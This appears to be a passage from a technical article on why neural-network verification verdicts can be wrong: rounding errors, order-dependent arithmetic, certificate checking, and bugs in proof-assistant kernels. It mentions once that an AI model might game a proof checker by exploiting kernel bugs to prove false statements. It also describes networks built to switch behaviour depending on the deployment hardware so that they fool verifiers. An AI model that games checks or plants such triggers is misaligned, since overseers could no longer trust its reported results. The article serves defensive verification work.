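The dimmed images were chosen to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, and most images have a larger margin. A verifier with looser bounds also leaves some margin by accident. CROWN, which uses such bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed versions, so the attack had no certificate to refute. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN, but only by designing a network for the purpose.

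### When loose bounds absorb the rounding

Murray tested whether loose bounds give enough protection, using a certifier from earlier work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in its own arithmetic. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the input moves. If the winning score leads every other score by more than L × ε, no input within distance ε can change the answer. Because L covers the worst case anywhere in the input space, it usually overstates the change near a given image.

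Murray found false certificates for ordinary networks, but only for distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found a misclassified neighbour within the standard distance for 24 of the approved images. For similar networks, it refuted 204 certificates on clothing images and 370 on colour photographs.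 These are minimum figures, because the search can miss cases.

How far to trust a verdict therefore depends largely on who supplied the network. Rounding is unlikely to overturn a result that holds by a wide margin on a network the user trained in the ordinary way. If an outsider supplied the weights, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic gives little protection, because the outsider may have chosen weights that make the deployed network behave differently.

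### When nobody knows the order of operations

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) described the general problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact output of the ideal network, and *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network may produce in an environment that can vary from run to run. Developers use interval arithmetic and its variants to guarantee theoretical soundness, but the paper proves that a verifier using these methods is not necessarily practically sound.

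The sum from the start of this section shows why. A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. A device that adds in the other order returns 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the device's order, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer and the device's.

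Interval bounds are safe if the verifier and the device perform the same operations in the same order and format. At each step, the device's rounded result then lies between the verifier's rounded-down lower bound and rounded-up upper bound. When the order is unknown, trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because there are three ways to add three numbers and 34,459,425 ways to add ten. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

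Extra precision in the verifier does not solve the problem either. In double precision, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is exactly 1, so the verifier's interval is again [1, 1], but a single-precision device returns 0.

Szász and colleagues also built networks that exploit this uncertainty. Part of the network computes a sum whose result depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and this result switches the rest of the network between two behaviours. The trigger is the environment, whereas Zombori and colleagues had hidden it in the input. The same file can therefore be safe on the machine used for verification and unsafe on the one used for deployment. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on such networks and found them all vulnerable.

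Ordinary testing can miss the problem for the same reason. The previous section recommended running known inputs through the original and the exported network, but that test can reveal this kind of switch only if it uses the deployment hardware and software. Even then, a later change of processor or library can make the test out of date.

### Verifying the program instead of the formula

Another approach is to verify the code that will run. *Software verifiers* such as CBMC and ESBMC analyse C programs and can model 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, so they can find errors that don't exist in the ideal network.

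Manino and colleagues illustrate this with SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|, and over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows. Single precision can exactly store, for example, both x = 15 and x = 15 + 3 × 2^−20 (about 15.00000286).

| Step | x = 15 | Larger x, exact | Larger x, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + x | 16 | 16 + 3 × 2^−20 | 16 + 4 × 2^−20 |
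| x divided by 1 + x | 0.9375 | 0.937500011 | 0.937499940 |

Just above 16, single-precision numbers are 2 × 2^−20 apart. The processor cannot store 16 + 3 × 2^−20, so it rounds up. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient too small, so SoftSign falls by about 0.00000006 when it should rise. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would correctly prove that the ideal function never decreases, but that conclusion would be false for the program. An error this small may never matter, but confirming that requires analyzing the whole network.

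Software verifiers cannot yet do that reliably. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. For some single-variable functions, the team established the right answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. For most of the others, they constructed the program so that the answer was known, or had a counterexample to confirm it.

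Eight software verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition and had up to 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were incorrect, and the rest were inconclusive.

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly falsified | False proof | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
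| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Of the 225 incorrect verdicts, 215 were false reports of a violation, which are less dangerous than false proofs. All ten false proofs came from PeSCo, on networks that encode logic puzzles. ESBMC gave the most correct answers among the tools that made no mistakes. Manino and colleagues all help develop ESBMC, though they used the competition version unchanged.

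Many of the errors involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose exact rounding depends on the library. When the team supplied the source code of one such library, almost all the incorrect verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared. With the same code, CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts, but most of them were wrong.

Results also vary between versions of a tool. The 2022 and 2023 releases of ESBMC implemented an unrelated proof method incorrectly, which nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The fixes reduced ESBMC's incorrect verdicts from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but made ten mistakes, while the 2026 version solved only 114 and made none.

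Size is the other obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the programs containing a single network layer. Of the 296 programs from control tasks such as docking a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to leave a margin. A user might prove robustness up to a distance of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, or require h(x) > 0.001 instead of h(x) > 0. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless someone has proved that the errors are smaller than the margin. In one of their cases, tiny changes to the pixels overcame a lead of 0.00032 in the network's scores. A network's developer can also multiply all its scores by a large constant, which enlarges the rounding errors too.

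*Directed rounding* means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the verifier's own rounding errors cannot make the bounds too narrow. A verifier can also cover the deployed network by widening each bound further to allow for the device's errors. According to the slides for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), the tool GPUPoly does this by moving the numbers in a sum to the next storable value, because the device may add them in a different order.

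The drawback is that the bounds grow at every operation. Murray ran GPUPoly's single-precision analysis on five image classifiers. For the handwritten-digit classifier, the analysis certified about 90% of the test images as both robust and correctly classified. For each of the other four, it certified 0.02% or less.

A *sound floating-point encoding* applies the same idea to a mixed-integer solver. FMIPVerify, which Murray describes, represents each rounded result by a range of real numbers, which it gives to the solver as constraints. The solver must also be conservative about its own rounding, or it may lose a solution as MIPVerify did. FMIPVerify's published tests used images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Solvers that calculate with exact fractions, as some certificate checkers do, don't round, but their answers apply only to a network that doesn't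 round either.

*Fixed-point deployment* changes the network instead of the verifier. If every activation and every weight is a multiple of 1/16, each product is a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's total error is always less than half of that, or about 0.002, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of the additions. With whole-number arithmetic, no rounding occurs as long as the sums do not overflow. The developer has to accept a coarser network and usually has to train it with this in mind. Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied such networks much less than ordinary ones.

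Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz test but subtracts a proven allowance for rounding. It certifies an input x if, for every competing label,

m(x) − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m(x) is the winning label's lead as the deployed network computes it. The argument takes three steps. The exact lead at x can be smaller than m(x) by at most E₁. Moving to another input within distance ε reduces the exact lead by at most L × ε. At the new input, the deployed network's lead can fall short of the exact one by at most E₂. If the total is still positive, the deployed network gives the same answer throughout. A single Lipschitz constant could not do this job, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical.

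The allowance comes from a standard bound on rounding errors. When a computer adds n products, the error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero, where u is 2^−24 in single precision. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, the factor is about 0.00018. The bound holds for every order of addition, so the user does not need to know which order the device uses. The certifier carries the errors forward through the layers and checks that no number becomes too large to store.

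On handwritten digits, the allowance reduced the share of test images certified as robust only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Before deployment, a user can also run the network in double precision to measure part of the error instead of assuming the worst case. This raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. Certification took at most about 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and the tool rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. It handles only networks of fully connected ReLU layers.

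Each remedy covers the deployed network only under certain conditions:

| Remedy | What must be true of the deployed system |
|---|---|
| Added margin | Its rounding errors are smaller than the margin, which the method does not check |
| Directed rounding | It uses the format and operations that the verifier models, and the same order unless the bounds allow for others |
| Floating-point encoding for a mixed-integer solver | Its operations and format match the encoded ones |
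| Fixed-point deployment | Its errors are small enough to round away, or it uses whole numbers without overflow |
| Murray's Lipschitz method | It rounds each operation separately to the nearest number and keeps very small numbers |
| Software verification | Its compiler, mathematical library and processor behave as the verifier assumes |

Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, replaces very small single-precision numbers with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. To cover this case, Murray derived larger error terms on paper but did not prove them correct in Rocq. Optimised routines such as Winograd also violate the assumptions of many analyses, so Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of verifiers state exactly which implementations their results cover.

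Measurement tools such as FPRev can find the order in which a device adds numbers. Developers can also force every run to use the same order, but *TAO* notes that this reduces speed and takes engineering effort.

Low-precision hardware remains the hardest case, and many accelerators are optimised for 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, u is 2^−11, and the error factor for a neuron with 3,072 inputs rises to about 3.5, so the possible error is larger than the sum itself. In Murray's tests at that precision, neither the new certifier nor GPUPoly could certify any images.

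## Asking for a certificate and checking it

Even if the statement and the arithmetic are right, a "verified" verdict still depends on a large program having no relevant bug. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) report in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code. A verifier can reduce this dependence by writing a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a separate *proof checker* can check. Duong and colleagues' checker has 800 lines.

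Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. A verifier has to choose which neuron or input range to split next and which bounds to combine, and it discards much of what it computes. The checker receives only the steps that worked, and has to confirm that each step is valid and that together they cover every case.

### A certificate for the small network

The network from the first section is small enough to certify by hand. Write a for ReLU(s + 0.5) and b for ReLU(s), so that h(s) = 0.5 + a − b. To prove h(s) > 0, assume the opposite, h(s) ≤ 0, which is the same as a − b ≤ −0.5. Then split the inputs at s = 0, where the second neuron switches on, and add up inequalities in each half:

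| Source of the inequality | Left half (s ≤ 0) | Right half (s ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption h(s) ≤ 0 | a − b ≤ −0.5 | a − b ≤ −0.5 |
| First neuron | −a ≤ 0, since a ReLU is never negative | s − a ≤ −0.5, since a ReLU is never less than its input |
| Second neuron | b ≤ 0, since it is off | b − s ≤ 0, since it passes s through |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −0.5 | 0 ≤ −1 |

Both sums are impossible, so h(s) ≤ 0 cannot hold in either half. The certificate consists of the split and the two lists of inequalities. Neither list uses the limits −1 ≤ s ≤ 1, so the certificate proves that h is positive for every real number s, which is slightly more than required.

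The buggy tool from the first section "verified" the false property 0.2 + b − a > 0 because it used the smallest value of a, which is 0, where it needed the largest. To write that reasoning as a certificate, the tool would have to add the inequality a ≤ 0, which a checker would not find among the constraints. With the actual constraint, a ≤ 1.5, the inequalities sum to 0 ≤ 1.3, which is not a contradiction.

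No other choice of inequalities would give a valid certificate. The input s = 0 violates the property, so it satisfies every constraint in the list, and adding true inequalities always gives another true inequality. A correct checker will therefore reject any certificate for a false property, whatever bug produced it.

### The Farkas lemma

The same method works for any set of linear constraints. Collect all the variables (inputs, neuron values and outputs) in a list v, and write the constraints as Av ≤ c, with one inequality per row. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, defines a certificate of infeasibility as a list of multipliers λ, one per row, such that

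λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀc < 0.

To use it, you multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results. The first condition keeps the inequalities pointing the same way, since a negative multiplier would reverse them. The second makes all the variables cancel. The third makes the right side negative, so the sum has the form 0 ≤ (a negative number). In the small example, the multipliers were 1 for the inequalities in the table and 0 for all the others.

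The *Farkas lemma* is the theorem that, for any such system, either some v satisfies all the constraints or a list of multipliers like this exists, but not both. A verifier that correctly finds a linear system infeasible can therefore always get a certificate for it. If the numbers in the constraints are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too, so a checker can do the arithmetic exactly.

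The certificate also needs splits because ReLU is not linear. Once a split fixes whether a neuron is on or off, its ReLU becomes a linear equation. Each leaf needs only one multiplier per constraint, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### How Marabou writes a proof

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou, a verifier that works much like Reluplex. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce certificates for "verified" answers.

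Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first neuron's output, and its own output is y. The question for the solver is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree with three leaves:

- If the first neuron is off, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
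- If the first neuron is on and the second is off, y is 0, which is less than 0.25.
- If both are on, the second neuron's input must be at least 0. But it equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

For the last leaf, Marabou writes the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), which has one multiplier for each of the five equations that describe the network at that point. The multipliers may be negative because an equation still holds when both sides are multiplied by a negative number. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and uses the bounds on the variables to show that the total can never be 0.

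Marabou builds the tree while it searches, in four steps.

1. **Record where each equation came from.** Marabou solves linear constraints with the *simplex algorithm*, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. For each new equation, it keeps the multipliers that produce it from the original ones. When an equation contradicts the bounds, those multipliers are the certificate for that leaf.
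2. **Justify the current bounds.** A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of these steps play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps just one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates it so that it always refers back to the original bounds.
3. **Write lemmas for facts that addition cannot prove.** If a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. This follows from the definition of ReLU and not from any sum of equations. Marabou stores such a bound as a lemma, together with the vector that justifies the first bound and the name of the rule.
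4. **Record each split.** A split adds two branches to the tree, one for each state of the neuron.

The checker starts at the root and confirms that the constraints there match the original query. It then walks through the tree, confirming that the branches at each split cover both states of an actual neuron in the network, that each lemma uses a rule from an agreed list, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. It never divides, so it is less prone to rounding errors than the simplex algorithm.

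If a leaf fails the check, either the verdict is wrong, or the verdict is right and only the record of it is wrong. Isac and colleagues pass the failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with sound arithmetic. Such solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but one leaf is a much smaller problem.

They tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou verified 113. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and 77 failed. Any unproved leaf could contain a violation, and the 77 were spread over 16 of the 113 verdicts, so about one verdict in seven was unproved until cvc5 checked its failed leaves. It confirmed all 77, in under 20 seconds each.

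Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. However, the team had not yet adapted all of Marabou's bound-tightening methods to produce proofs, and it switched off the unadapted ones for the experiment. The 5.7% probably doesn't include any slowdown from running without them.

### Exact arithmetic and a checker with its own proof

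Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the first checker for these proofs was part of Marabou. It was written in C++ and used floating point, so it could make the kind of error it was meant to detect. Suppose the constants in a sum are 2^53, 1, −2^53 and −1. Their exact total is 0, and 0 ≤ 0 is not a contradiction. A double-precision program that adds them in that order loses the first 1 to rounding, gets −1 and wrongly accepts the leaf.

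Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, which let them run the checker and prove theorems about the same code. The new version uses exact arithmetic, which removes the rounding errors and makes the proof manageable. The argument behind a leaf certificate relies on terms cancelling exactly, and rounded numbers may not cancel. The team proved a version of the Farkas lemma in Imandra and used it to show that the checker accepts a leaf only if its constraints have no solution.

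This proof covers the checker, not Marabou. Bugs in Marabou can at worst cause it to produce certificates that the checker rejects. Cordeiro and colleagues consider this the main attraction of certificates, because developers need to verify only the simple checker and not the verifier, which they keep changing to make it faster.

Formal verification makes the Imandra checker slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose faster but unverified data structures, or accept some parts of a proof without checking them. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues write in *PICID* (2025) that the Imandra checker is the only formally verified one they know of for such proofs, but that it is limited to small networks because it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use.

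### Certificates for larger networks

Duong and colleagues made certificates smaller with a format called APTP (activation pattern tree proof), which lists the leaves of the tree but omits the multipliers. For the small network above, the proof would have two entries, "second neuron off" and "second neuron on". The checker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. It then rebuilds the constraints for each leaf and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to check whether they have a solution.

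Most leading verifiers split on neurons, so this format suits many of them. The team adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce proofs in it. Typical proofs were small, with a median of 36 leaves for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN, but the largest had more than 10,000.

The test set contained 400 true properties of 16 networks, which had between 64 and 3,920 neurons. With 1,000 seconds for each problem, NeuralSAT and the new checker together verified and checked 363 properties, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. Part of that difference comes from NeuralSAT being a faster verifier, not from the checkers. On the 200 problems with convolutional networks, the usual type for images, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 177, and Marabou and its checker completed 1.

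However, the 800-line checker relies on Gurobi, a large program that uses floating point, and the proof that the checker is correct assumes that Gurobi is correct too. Duong and colleagues suggest using several such solvers to guard against errors in one. Even with Gurobi alone, the method would catch many mistakes, including a lost region or the planted bug from the first section. It would be much less reliable at catching the rounding errors from the previous section.

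PICID, a verifier by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, puts every step in the certificate. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false logic, and writes its proofs in *Alethe*, a standard format for SMT solvers. The independent program Carcara can check Alethe proofs with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is far smaller than PICID and its developers did not write it for one verifier. Other software can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle and, for some of the rules, into Rocq.

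PICID also uses its certificates to speed up the search. Suppose it has fixed the states of 20 neurons and finds a contradiction, but only three of those choices have nonzero multipliers in the certificate. The contradiction doesn't depend on the other 17, so PICID can skip every other region with the same three choices. On average, PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times as fast on "verified" queries as a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs.

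The table shows PICID's results without parallel processing. The times are averages in seconds.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Verdicts of "verified" | Valid certificates | Incomplete or invalid | No certificate | Time to verify | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 631 | 503 |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 128 | 45 |
| SAFENLP | 128 | 246 | 200 | 0 | 46 | 165 | 67 |
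| MNIST_FC | 512–1,024 | 209 | 201 | 0 | 8 | 367 | 18 |

Of the 504 certificates, 500 were valid. Three of the four exceptions came from CERSYVE, where rounding errors caused problems for both PICID and Marabou. In two of those cases, PICID wrote invalid proofs, which Carcara rejected. In another, PICID reported "verified" although Marabou had found a violation. Before writing a leaf, PICID tests its multipliers, and if they don't work, it marks the leaf as a *hole*, a step without a proof. The certificate for the wrong verdict contained holes, which showed where the violation might be. Without a certificate, a user would have had no sign that this verdict differed from the others.

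*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a program that shrinks proofs by working backwards from each contradiction and deleting every lemma that did not contribute to it. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the running time.

The other idea is to certify a smaller network. Many verifiers use *abstraction*, which merges neurons that behave alike and replaces them with a range wide enough to include all their possible values. In the left half of the small example, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so a verifier could replace that neuron with the range [0, 0.5]. The smaller network's output is still at least 0.5 everywhere in that half.

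*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the certificate for such a verdict into two parts. One proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network allows for everything the original can do, so the property carries over. Existing verifiers can already produce the first part, and the paper works out how to produce the second for CORA, a verifier that merges neurons in this way. Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect smaller proofs, but they describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured proof sizes.

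### Why certificates are routine for SAT solvers but not for fast verifiers

*SAT solvers* decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and they have produced certificates for years. The formula is a list of *clauses*, such as "x or not-y or z", and the solver adds clauses that it learns as it runs. If it derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the formula has no solution. The list of learned clauses is then a proof of this, and writing it down takes little extra work.

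The two best-known formats, DRAT and LRAT, differ in how much work they leave to the checker. A DRAT file lists the clauses, and the checker has to find the justification for each one. An LRAT file also gives the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify each new one. This makes checking simple enough that researchers have proved LRAT checkers correct. CaDiCaL produces PICID's logical steps in LRAT format.

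Proofs can also be checked while the solver runs. In the 2026 SAT Competition, the solver Mallob won the track for 32 processor cores, solving 300 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Its developers also entered a version that checks its proofs in real time. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, the research group behind Mallob, reports that this version "performed significantly weaker overall" but gave extremely high confidence in its results. It also used a different solver internally (CaDiCaL instead of Kissat), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to checking.

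The same group has developed PalRUP, a format that lets many processors write and check parts of one proof at the same time. Neural network verifiers could benefit from a similar format. When PICID ran on 16 cores, it verified 110 ACAS Xu queries instead of 95, but the average time to check a proof doubled to 1,014 seconds, and checking ran out of time or memory for 11 of them.

The fastest neural network verifiers are harder to certify because much of their speed comes from approximate bounds, which they compute for whole layers at a time. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues left such methods out of PICID because they are difficult to turn into detailed proofs, and they acknowledge that PICID is slower as a result. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT verified 135 queries in an average of 76 seconds, while PICID verified 95 in an average of 631 seconds. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's verdicts had a checked certificate,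 compared with 94 of PICID's.

Elboher and colleagues mention two more drawbacks. Large proofs take up memory that the search needs, and developers have to switch off any optimisation for which they have not yet worked out a proof. Competitions give developers little reason to accept these drawbacks. VNN-COMP awards points for correct answers and nothing extra for a certificate.

A user can get around part of this by checking the many versions of a network made during development with a fast verifier, then certifying the version that will be deployed with a slower one. Duong and colleagues suggest something similar within a single tool, which would switch to a strategy that produces simpler proofs once all the properties hold.

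### Proving the verifier itself correct

Developers can also try to prove that the verifier gives only correct verdicts. Users then don't need a certificate for each verdict, which helps when certificates would be too large to check. But the developers have to prove every optimisation correct before they can use it, and so far this has kept such verifiers small or specialised.

One example is the robustness certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray from the previous section, published at the CAV conference in 2025. Its proof shows that if it certifies an image, every image within the stated distance gets the same label. The proof covers only exact arithmetic, so the false certificates that Murray later found do not contradict it. The method handles only this kind of property, and because its bounds are loose, it cannot certify every robust image.

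Rocq-NN-Roll, a verifier written and proved correct in Rocq, handles a wider range of properties, but according to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, it works only on networks of a few neurons.

In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) chose to prove only the partitioning part of a verifier called VeRAPAk. This Python program cuts the set of allowed inputs into boxes and passes each box to another verifier, which the user can choose. If that verifier can't decide, VeRAPAk cuts the box into smaller ones. An error in the cutting could leave a region of inputs unchecked without warning.

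The team wrote a model of the cutting procedure in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each function must do and the SMT solver Z3 tries to prove it. If VeRAPAk cuts a box into d slices along each of M inputs, the proof shows that

- the result is exactly d^M boxes
- every one of them lies inside the original box
- no two overlap, except at their edges
- their volumes add up to the original volume.

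For example, dividing each side of a 10 by 8 rectangle into four gives 16 pieces of 2.5 by 2. The procedure takes about 100 lines of Dafny, and the proof brings the total to about 400. Z3 checks everything in just over two minutes.

The team also proved that the cutting eventually stops. This took an extra assumption, because with exact numbers a box can be halved forever. The model limits how many more times each box can be cut, on the grounds that floating-point numbers cannot get arbitrarily close together. The limit is too high to be of practical use. For an image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, it allows 116,816 successive cuts when each cut halves one pixel's range. The proof therefore rules out an endless loop in the model, but a search could still take longer than a user can wait.

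The proof assumes that the chosen verifier is right about each box and that a sorting function from NumPy, a Python library, works correctly. The most important limitation is that the proof covers the Dafny model, while users run the Python program. To compare the two, Davis and colleagues generated 100,000 random boxes, tested whether the Python code's results had the properties they had proved for the model, and found no violations.

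These tests had to allow for rounding, so they ignored very small discrepancies. One occurs when a computer uses the published formula in double precision to cut the range from 0 to 1 into six slices. The last slice ends at 1 − 2^−53, so no slice contains the input 1. A gap this small will hardly ever matter, but the program can produce it even though the proof rules it out.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

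A certificate proves that a set of constraints has no solution. Someone still has to check that those constraints describe the right network and the right property. Marabou and PICID both simplify the query before recording a proof, and no certificate covers that step. In PICID's experiments, simplification alone settled 54 queries, which are the ones without a certificate in the table. For the others, a mistake in simplifying the network would lead to a valid certificate for the wrong constraints.

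Splitting a property can cause the same problem. A violation of an MNIST_FC property can take any of nine forms, and PICID can't yet handle "or" in a property, so the team split each property into nine queries. Nine valid certificates prove the original property only if those queries cover all nine forms.

A certificate also can't show that the property is the intended one, but it can help reveal a vacuous proof. In the second section's example, someone swapped the limits on s, so the file required both s ≥ 1 and s ≤ −1. The certificate for that file would add −s ≤ −1 and s ≤ −1 to get 0 ≤ −2, which is valid but uses none of the network's constraints. A certificate in which all the network's constraints have a multiplier of zero is a reason to recheck the input set.

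The certificate for h(s) > 0 applies to the network as computed with real numbers. If the deployed network rounds, it also needs one of the remedies from the previous section, even when the checker uses exact arithmetic.

If a supplier sends only a report that the certificate passed, the customer still has to trust the supplier's software. The customer should ask for the certificate itself and run the checker on their own copies of the network and the property. If the checker accepts only simplified constraints, the customer also needs a way to confirm that these match the originals.

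## How far to trust the proof checker itself

A certificate moves the user's trust from a large verifier to a small checker, but the checker is also a program and can have bugs. For a theorem in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, including the theorems behind TorchLean, the checker is the kernel, which makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. In 2026 people working with AI models found several ways to make kernels accept proofs of false statements.

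### Two designs for a small trusted core

In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues built a proof assistant called Edinburgh LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), and systems that share its design are called *LCF-style*. In these systems, "theorem" is a data type in a programming language, and only a short list of functions can create values of that type. Each function implements one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write search programs of any size, but the language's type system lets them create theorems only by calling these functions. Isabelle and HOL Light work this way, and HOL Light's core is about 500 lines long.

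Nicolaas de Bruijn took a different approach in the late 1960s with Automath, a system that records each proof in full as a *proof object*, which a separate program can check. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if this checking program can be simple enough for a sceptic to write their own. A proof object is therefore a certificate in the sense of the previous section, and the kernel is its checker.

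Lean and Rocq use proof objects. A statement is a *type*, a proof is an expression of that type, and checking a proof means checking types, much as a compiler does. For example, a Lean proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes h, a proof of "A and B", and returns the pair (h.2, h.1), where h.2 is the second part of h, which proves B, and h.1 is the first part, which proves A. The kernel works out the type of this function and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

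Both designs protect users from bugs in the search programs. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list a bug in *grind*, an automatic search tool, that in one case produced an invalid proof. The kernel rejected the proof, so the bug left a statement unproved instead of causing Lean to accept an invalid proof.

The designs differ in how easily an outsider can recheck a proof with different software. An LCF-style system normally keeps the theorem and discards the steps, so rechecking it means running the same software again. A Lean user can export the proof object as a plain data file and give it to a different checker. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and another is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

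### What a proof of False does

In these systems, "False" is a statement that should have no proof. Any other statement follows from it, just as anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. If a kernel accepts one proof of False, another line or two can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, or that a network never advises "clear of conflict" at the wrong moment.

A proof that exploits a kernel bug is harder to notice than the vacuous proofs in the second section, because its theorem can have a flawless statement with no assumptions at all. Vacuous proofs rely on contradictory assumptions, which a careful reader can find in the theorem.

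Finding such a bug does not make existing theorems false, since almost no proofs use the faulty code. But the kernel's acceptance of a proof is no longer enough to show that the proof is valid. How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof. Most of the bugs below require a deliberately constructed input, which an honest user is very unlikely to produce. Someone trying to deceive the user, or an AI model that has learned to get past the checker by any available means, might well produce one.

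### The record in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Isabelle has had soundness bugs despite its LCF design. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published one that takes only three lines. It relies on Isabelle letting users declare a constant before defining it. The first line declares a constant c that is either true or false, the second defines a type T whose elements are the values in the set {true, c}, and the third defines c to mean "T has more than one element". This is a contradiction, because T has more than one element exactly when c is false.

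- If c is true, the set is just {true}, so T has one element and c is false.
- If c is false, the set is {true, false}, so T has two elements and c is true.

Each case contradicts itself, so False follows. Isabelle checked definitions for circularity but missed circular definitions that passed through a type, which later versions catch. The rules of logic were correct. The mistake was in the code that admits new definitions, and the soundness of every proof assistant depends on such code as well as on its logic.

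Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. In one, a component that evaluates functions quickly could confuse the values of a type with more than 256 constructors (the basic forms that a value can take). The team behind MetaRocq, a project to verify Rocq's kernel, put the average at about one critical bug a year. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro attributes these bugs to the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel, and writes that Lean's designers hoped to avoid such bugs with a simpler kernel.

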